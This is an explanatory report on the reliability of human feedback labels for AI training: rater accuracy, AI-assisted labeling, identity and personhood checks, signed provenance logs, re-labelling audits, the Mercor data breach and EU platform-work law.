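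The developer still has to find out whether raters can apply the rules. In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, workers caught 82% of planted errors that were simple misspellings of a number, but only 31% of those that required understanding the written definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. One company's figure was correct, but seeing why required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers got it right. A label made under a complicated rulebook may therefore reflect neither the rater's opinion nor a correct application of the rules.

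For other purposes the developer wants the rater's own opinion. Tamber and colleagues argue that people's judgments partly define what counts as a privacy violation, so a rulebook that settled every case in advance would defeat the purpose of asking them. A developer that needs both kinds of label could ask which reply in each pair follows the guidelines better and, separately, which one the rater prefers. If it combines the two questions, it can't tell afterwards which one the rater answered.

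### What people notice that models miss

If AI can supply a plausible label for almost anything, a developer needs to know what is lost when AI labels replace people's own judgments. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) studies the complaints and corrections that users write in ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. For each answer they had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in four different ways, such as deleting a crucial detail or reversing a condition. It also wrote a message, as if from a user, explaining the error. Two models then revised the answers, with and without that message. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, and a third model judged whether each revision had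 dealt with the problem:

| Source of the problem | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B (a small model) | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversation | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversation | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The paper elsewhere gives somewhat higher figures for the small model on planted errors, with a similar gap. Even a message saying only that something was wrong helped a little.

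Next, the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, to choose between the two revisions. They looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, so there was a correct choice. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, the judge chose correctly in 55% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the revision that was still wrong. Revisions made without feedback tended to improve style more than substance, and the judge seems to have favored the better style.

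The title claims more than the experiments show. In the half of the study with planted errors, the model that planted the errors also wrote the messages about them, so the results show the value of outside information, whoever supplies it. Only the real conversations give evidence about people, and the measurements there are shaky. A human annotator and the automated judge agreed only weakly on whether a problem was fixed (kappa = 0.24). The judge also assessed whether the revision did what the user wanted, which favours the revision made with access to the user's message.

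The researchers also left out feedback that expressed only a personal wish, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. This exclusion makes sense for training a model that serves everyone, but it removes information that only the user could have had. A user may also have run the code or cooked the recipe, which a model comparing two texts can't do.

On planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs correctly 88% of the time when it could have repaired the original error without help, and 72% when it couldn't. So a model is a worse judge of problems it can't solve itself. A developer that discards human labels a strong model disagrees with will throw out some careless work, but also some labels in which people noticed what the model missed. The developer also loses this information when raters copy a chatbot's verdict.

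### When AI help makes a better label

Unaided human judgment is often poor, and some researchers think protecting it is the wrong goal. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had 475 crowdworkers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual workers were right 75% of the time, and majority votes 81%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 88% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people checked the sentences the AI was unsure about, and to 91.3% when those people had AI assistance.

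Workers relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation or confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Showing only this evidence leaves the judgment to the rater, much as looking up a fact would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI, which could cancel out the benefit of having a person involved.

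Other results are less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave crowdworkers hard questions on which GPT-5-mini had little confidence, on subjects including science, long documents and the detection of deception. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7%, or about one fewer correct answer. People's accuracy rose by 17 points where the model's suggestions were right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where they were wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which covers court rulings against people who don't respond to a lawsuit, reviewers also accepted some wrong recommendations, but they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones.

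All of these tasks have answers that someone can check, so a developer can reasonably prefer the assisted label. It should judge the label by its accuracy and worry less about whether the rater would have reached it alone. The same goes for applying a clear rulebook. Assistance is a poor choice when the label is supposed to measure what people like, because nobody can tell whether a suggestion corrected the rater's answer or swayed it. It is also a poor choice for evaluating the model that made the suggestions, as GPT-4's jump from 0.47 to 0.79 shows, or for finding mistakes that models share, because people following a model's advice will tend to repeat them.

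The benefit may not last even for fact-checking. As Jain and colleagues' workers gained practice, the search results stopped helping them, and assistance that pointed towards an answer made them less accurate. Most crowdworkers in these experiments did a task once or twice, whereas professional raters do the same task for months.

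## Identity checks and signed records of who gave the feedback

Collecting a rater's answer before showing them a suggestion does little good if somebody else is using the account. Vendors therefore check raters' identities at sign-up, and some keep checking during the work. Most of these checks test whether a real and unique person holds the account. Fewer show whether that person did a given task, and hardly any show whether the label is the person's own judgment or has been altered since.

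### From phone numbers to supervised offices

The cheapest check is to send a code to a phone or ask for a payment card, which makes each extra account cost something. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that people can get virtual phone numbers and virtual cards, so neither shows that two accounts belong to two people. The survey firm Verasight says in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that it accepts only US mobile numbers from a paid carrier. This raises the price of a second account, but a rater earning $15 an hour would earn back the cost of a $20 phone number in under two hours. Payout details are slightly more useful, because several accounts paid through one bank account probably belong to one person. They don't expose a rented account, since the money still goes to the registered owner.

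A vendor can also record each rater's device and network address. Verasight compares the place where someone starts a survey with the place where they registered, and looks for VPNs. Over months of work, these records give weak evidence about whether the same person is still doing the tasks. A sudden change of laptop and city may mean a change of person, or that an honest rater has moved house. People who rent accounts get around location checks with a proxy in the account owner's country. Some device makers will certify that a device is genuine, and Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that Apple devices can use such certificates to skip CAPTCHAs. The certificate doesn't show who is holding the device, and one person can own several devices.

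Checking an identity document against a live selfie is harder to get around. The rater photographs a passport or driving licence and films their face, and software compares the two. Many passports contain a chip with data signed by the issuing government, so a phone can confirm that the passport is authentic. A photograph of a plastic licence contains no signed data to check. Adler and colleagues report that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of anyone holding a supposed licence, and that fraudsters can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. Official US guidance suggests asking applicants to move their heads to show that the video is live, but AI-generated faces can increasingly do this too.

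Someone can pass a check that matches their face to their passport and still sign up twice, for example with passports from two countries. To catch this, the vendor has to compare each new face with every face on file. Suppose its software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. With 100,000 raters on file, about 9.5% of honest newcomers would match somebody, and staff would have to review each case.

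A video interviewer can ask unexpected questions and test whether a supposed doctor knows any medicine. Litman's team used interviews to show that suspected bots were people. But software can now put one person's face on another during a live call, and a candidate can send a stand-in or read answers from an off-camera chatbot. If the interviewer is an AI, as at Mercor, perhaps no human ever sees the candidate. A bigger weakness of both interviews and document checks is that the real account holder can pass them honestly and then hand the account to someone else.

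Screen and keystroke monitoring continues after sign-up, so it is better suited to the task question. It can show that software is operating the page or that a rater answers in two seconds, but not who is at the keyboard, so some vendors add face checks. If a vendor demands selfies at random moments and the owner of a rented account can reach the camera in time for half of them, the chance of passing five in a row is about 3%. An owner who lives with the person using the account would pass nearly all of them. Monitoring software also records only the device it runs on, so it misses a rater consulting a chatbot on a phone.

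The strongest arrangement is an office where staff check identities at the door, and raters work on the vendor's computers and leave their phones outside. This answers the person and task questions about as well as anything can, and removes the easiest ways to consult a chatbot. But it doesn't prove that raters read what they rate, and it depends on supervisors whose employer may earn more when raters work faster. Few specialists would commute to an office to compare chatbot replies, so a developer might compare its other raters with a small supervised group, much as the study of 12 survey tests did with its 211 in-person participants.

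| Defence | Person | Task | Judgment | Record | Usual way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or payment check | Weak evidence | No | No | No | Virtual numbers and cards |
| Device and location signals | No | Weak evidence | No | No | A proxy in the right country |
| Identity document and live selfie | Yes, on that day | No | No | No | Faked video, or handing over the account later |
| Video interview | Yes, on that day | No | No | No | A stand-in, or handing over the account later |
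| Screen and keystroke monitoring | No | Partly | Weak evidence | No | A second device, or another person at the keyboard |
| Supervised workplace | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Careless work or complicit supervisors |

### Personhood credentials

Document checks leave vendors holding copies of passports and recordings of faces. Adler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed a way for people to prove less about themselves. A personhood credential is a digital credential showing that its holder is a real and unique person without revealing who. It relies on two things that AI systems can't do: pass as a person offline, and break modern cryptography. The proposal leaves the design open, but a typical version would work like this:

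1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer confirms that the person is real and hasn't already received a credential from it. It can use identity documents, biometrics (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints), or vouching by people it already trusts.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it in scrambled form, so that only the phone ever holds the secret.
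3. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the site that the phone holds a secret signed by the issuer, but reveals nothing else.
4. The phone also sends a pseudonym, H(secret, name of the site), and proves that it calculated it correctly. H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data change, and that nobody can turn back into the data.
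5. The credential expires after a while, and the person has to renew it.

A person always has the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can refuse them a second account or keep them out after a suspension. Different sites can't link a person's pseudonyms, even if they pool their records with the issuer.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so that no single body can shut someone out of the internet. A person could then hold a few accounts on a site, but not hundreds. If a vendor accepted three issuers, someone who wanted 40 rater accounts would need the credentials of at least 14 people.

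A vendor has to know its raters' names to pay them and deal with tax, so personhood credentials would be more useful to the developer that uses the labels. The developer could check that 5,000 distinct people produced its labels without relying on the vendor's word or receiving anyone's passport. But because the pseudonyms are unlinkable, a rater whom one vendor dismissed for cheating could sign up with another without being recognized. A personhood credential alone also doesn't show that its holder is a doctor, though the holder could combine it with a credential that does.

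#### The problem of lending

A credential shows that a real person enrolled, but somebody else may be using it. Adler and colleagues warn that if people can secretly lend credentials, "authentication farms" may emerge, where people verify accounts and hand them to bots. They propose making credentials expire frequently and repeatedly checking that the original holder still has them, though they concede that such checks are hard to do privately. They also rely on account limits, since each lender can supply only one account to a site that allows one per credential.

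That limit does little to stop owners from renting out rater accounts, because an owner typically lends just one. At the rate one seller quoted to AlgorithmWatch's reporters, an owner who kept 60% would earn $420 a week from someone working 20 hours, and most people would be willing to renew a credential every week for that much.

Lending has already happened on Idena, a blockchain project whose members prove they are human by taking tests at the same time, which makes it hard for one person to hold two accounts. Porcelli reports that members rented out their keys to "puppeteers" even though Idena was small, with several thousand members in 2022 according to Adler and colleagues.

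#### What exists today

The largest system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a purpose-built device to issue proofs of humanity. World's own count is about 18 million verified people, according to Porcelli, while Adler and colleagues cite 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Sam Altman co-founded both the company behind World and OpenAI, which he runs and which is one of the largest buyers of human feedback. Adler and colleagues state that their paper does not endorse World.

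Every European Union member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet will hold identification data that the state issues once per person. Porcelli quotes a European Commission paper that accepts that having this data would be enough to indicate that a user is human. But websites could use it to recognise the same person across visits, and only organisations that register with the authorities may request the data.

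Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes an intermediary that checks a person's wallet once and gives them a fixed number of anonymous tokens to use on websites. The intermediary signs each token without seeing it, using a blind signature, so it can't later tell where the person used it. The proposal isn't in use, and today's wallets would weaken it because they let people delete one pseudonym and create another, so someone could collect a fresh supply of tokens each time. A vendor that registered and asked for raters' names could enforce one account per person, but the raters would lose their anonymity.

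Porcelli acknowledges that a site couldn't tell a rented token from one that a person had lent to their own software, and that a person could vouch for a page that a machine had written. Tokens attached to feedback labels would have the same limits.

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists coercion, discrimination and error among the risks of checking that someone is human. No sign of humanity is universal, since some people have no iris to scan. A biometric error can also exclude someone permanently, because people can't change their fingerprints as they would a password. Adler and colleagues add that issuers would gain power over who can take part online, and that a hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. Some governments have restricted World's data collection, though they later lifted some of the restrictions.

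### A signed record, step by step

A provenance record is tamper-evident and lists which credential submitted which label, for which task, and when. It therefore shows what happened to a label after the rater clicked, which a personhood credential doesn't.

It depends on digital signatures. The rater's device creates a private key, which never leaves the device, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The device uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key. When raters sign up, they use their credential to register the public key. Each label then goes through these steps:

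1. The server sends the task with a fresh random number, n, and notes which task and rater it goes with.
2. The rater chooses a reply.
3. The device computes h = H(task), the hash of the task, and forms the message m = (h, n, label, time). It signs m with the private key to produce the signature s.
4. The server checks s against the rater's public key and h against the task that it sent. It also checks that it issued n to this rater for this task, and that it hasn't already accepted a label with the same n.
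5. The server adds m and s to a log and computes c_i = H(c_{i−1}, m_i, s_i), so that each value of c depends on every earlier entry. It sends the latest c to the developer, for example once a day.

Suppose a rater signs a record for task 12 with the random number 7f3a, label A and the time 14:02. The table lists ways to tamper with it:

| Attempt | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Someone without the private key invents a label | They can't produce a valid signature |
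| Someone submits the record a second time, to be paid twice or give the label extra weight | The server has already accepted 7f3a |
| Someone attaches the record to task 13 | The hash doesn't match task 13 |
| Someone changes A to B in the database | The signature no longer matches the message |
| Someone deletes the record | The later values of c no longer match the developer's copy |

The scheme needs a log because signatures alone would not reveal the deletion. If the log arranges its hashes in a tree, an auditor can confirm that one record is among a million by checking about 20 hashes. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already enter them in public logs of this kind, called Certificate Transparency logs. A common type of signature takes up 64 bytes, so the signatures for a million labels take up only 64 megabytes.

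A signature check would catch every label that somebody changed after the rater signed it, without relying on the rater's memory. Most participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment didn't notice that their choices had been swapped.

#### Gaps that depend on who runs the system

The random number has to be tied to one task to prevent the kind of misuse that is possible in Porcelli's design. Visitors there can spend stored tokens that aren't tied to any one website, so a dishonest site can take a visitor's token and spend it on another site. Porcelli also offers tokens tied to a single site, but the person then has to contact the intermediary the first time they visit each site.

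A vendor could also register thousands of its own keys and sign labels with them. Every signature would be valid, because a signature identifies a key, not a person. Each key therefore needs to be tied to a personhood credential.

The log also doesn't help if the vendor discards unwelcome labels before entering them. If the developer issued the random numbers itself, it could see which ones were never returned. Some would be missing because raters abandon tasks, but if the missing labels came mostly from one group of raters, the vendor would need to explain why.

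The vendor's page could also show one reply as the rater's choice but send the other to the device for signing, so the device would need to show the rater exactly what it was about to sign. The hash should cover everything on the page, including the instructions, the order of the replies and any AI suggestion.

Anyone who steals a private key can sign anything with it, so the key should be stored in a chip that prevents it from being copied out. Developers should also reject any label without a signature, since anyone can remove a signature. The signed metadata that some publishers attach to photographs can be removed in the same way.

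#### The second screen

Suppose one rater reads both replies, prefers B and clicks B. Another photographs the page with a phone and asks a chatbot which reply is better. The chatbot picks B, so the rater clicks B. Each rater's work device signs the task's hash, a random number, the label B and the time. The signed message doesn't record how the rater chose B, so checking the signature cannot distinguish the two raters.

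The recorded times might differ, but the second rater can wait before clicking. Some devices can certify that they are running an unmodified program, which would make it harder for software to click on the rater's behalf. This wouldn't stop the rater from consulting a phone next to the keyboard. Signed feedback has the same limitation as a signed contract, which shows that a person agreed to the text but not that they read it.

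### Re-labelling under supervision

The developer can get some evidence about judgment by having raters repeat part of their work under supervision. It picks a random sample of a rater's past items, and the rater judges them again in an office or on a watched call, without access to a chatbot. The developer then compares the new labels with the signed ones. Because of the signatures, it knows that any mismatch came from the rater and not from the vendor altering a label.

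If a rater uses a language model on 20% of items, and a quarter of those labels differ from the rater's own view, then 5% of all the rater's labels (0.20 × 0.25) misstate that view. If people always repeated their own judgments, re-checking n items would find at least one mismatch with probability 1 − 0.95^n, which is 64% for 20 items and 95% for 60.

But people don't always repeat their judgments, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in the PRISM ratings. Suppose honest raters change their answer on 5% of comparisons. Then 95% of them would also have at least one mismatch in 60 items, so the developer has to compare mismatch rates. The rater who uses a model would mismatch on about 9.5% of items. If the developer flagged anyone with six or more mismatches out of 60, it would catch about half of such raters and wrongly flag 8% of honest ones. To cut both error rates to 5%, it would need about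 350 items per rater.

The method works much better on a whole group. If 100 raters each re-judged 60 items, the developer would know their average mismatch rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. It could compare this with the rate for items that raters had judged twice under supervision, which shows how often people change their minds on their own. A gap of 4.5 points would be clear, though the developer still wouldn't know which raters were responsible.

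Re-labelling also exposes rented accounts well. If an account's owner came to the session and re-judged 20 pairs that a renter had labelled, and the public splits 80 to 20 on each pair, the owner and renter would disagree on about six. On these assumptions, 98% of rented accounts would have three or more mismatches, compared with 7.5% of honest ones. Labelling carefully would not help a renter avoid detection, because the test depends only on the renter and the owner being different people.

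It would miss raters who sincerely came to share the chatbot's view, which probably happens in some cases, since suggestions strongly influenced the workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. It also can't detect copying when the model and the rater agree. That does little harm to a reward model, since the label would have been the same, but it matters more if the developer needs human labels that are independent of AI, for example to check its own AI feedback.

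### What the checks cost raters

Each check excludes some people. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Others live far from an office that does the checks or can't afford a recent phone. A developer that wants to know what people in general prefer may therefore get feedback only from those who can pass the check.

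For example, suppose a check excludes a fifth of the people whom the developer wants to hear from. If 80% of the excluded people and 45% of everyone else prefer reply A, then 52% of the whole group prefers it. The verified labels would show only 45% support for A, so the check would reverse the majority even if none of the labels were false.

Monitoring is a burden even for people who pass every check. More than 40% of platform workers described invasive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like incentives, according to a report by Eurofound, an EU research agency. The figure comes from Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which relays the news site EUobserver, and it covers couriers and drivers as well as raters.

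#### The Mercor breach

Identity checks also create a store of data worth stealing. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI services. The code collected login credentials and was removed within hours, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about that claim.

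The most detailed account of the stolen data comes from people suing the company. Hausfeld, a law firm acting for the plaintiffs, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that their complaint cites reports of about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. If those figures are right, nearly three-quarters of the stolen data came from interviews and identity checks. The complaint also alleges that the attackers took facial biometrics, background checks, and screenshots that a monitoring program called Insightful had captured on workers' own devices. Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that a separate suit put the number of people affected at more than 40,000.

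These are allegations, and Mercor says it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits. By 23 April it faced at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which cites reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Plaintiffs also accuse it of passing data from workers' monitored computers to its clients.

A leak like this could also weaken the checks themselves, because a fraudster could use a recording of someone's face and voice, together with their passport, to pass a selfie check in that person's name. A vendor can reduce the risk by deleting the images and keeping only a note that the person passed. But it then has less evidence when it suspects that a different person has taken over the account, or when a rater disputes an accusation. A personhood credential avoids part of the problem because the vendor never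 receives the documents, though the issuer may still hold some.

#### Legal limits on monitoring and biometrics

US rules depend partly on the state. One of the Mercor suits relies on the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2020. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*, the act requires employers that analyse video interviews with AI to notify applicants, explain how the AI works, get their consent, and follow rules on keeping and deleting the recordings. The Mercor suit appears to be only the second under the act to reach federal court, so judges have had little chance to interpret it.

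The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is broader. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, it covers paid work that a platform organises using automated monitoring or decision systems, including work done entirely online, and applies to work performed in the EU wherever the platform is based. It would probably apply to a data vendor with raters in Spain, but it would not protect that vendor's raters in Kenya.

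The directive requires platforms to tell workers about automated monitoring and gives workers the right to contest significant decisions and have a person review them. It also bars platforms from monitoring private conversations, tracking off-duty workers, and predicting whether workers will join a union, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Platforms also may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, which would probably rule out software that supposedly detects boredom or dishonesty in a rater's face. A vendor that closes accounts automatically and refuses to explain why would have to change its procedures.

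Monitoring can also affect a rater's legal status. The directive presumes that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) lists automated monitoring among the relevant facts. A vendor that records a contractor's screen all day is therefore collecting evidence that the contractor is an employee, who may be entitled to holiday pay and social security contributions.

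Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which also relays EUobserver's reporting. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that hadn't published even a draft by late November. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for delays with a different directive. Until a country passes its own law, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. But the General Data Protection Regulation already applies throughout the EU and restricts the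 use of biometric data to identify people.

Article 7 of the directive also limits checks for duplicate accounts. It bans platforms from using automated systems to identify a worker by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's. A platform may still compare a rater's face with that rater's own stored picture. Once a country adopts the ban, a vendor can't search all its raters' faces for someone who has signed up twice. The vendor could instead rely on a credential from a state that already issues each person only one set of identification data.
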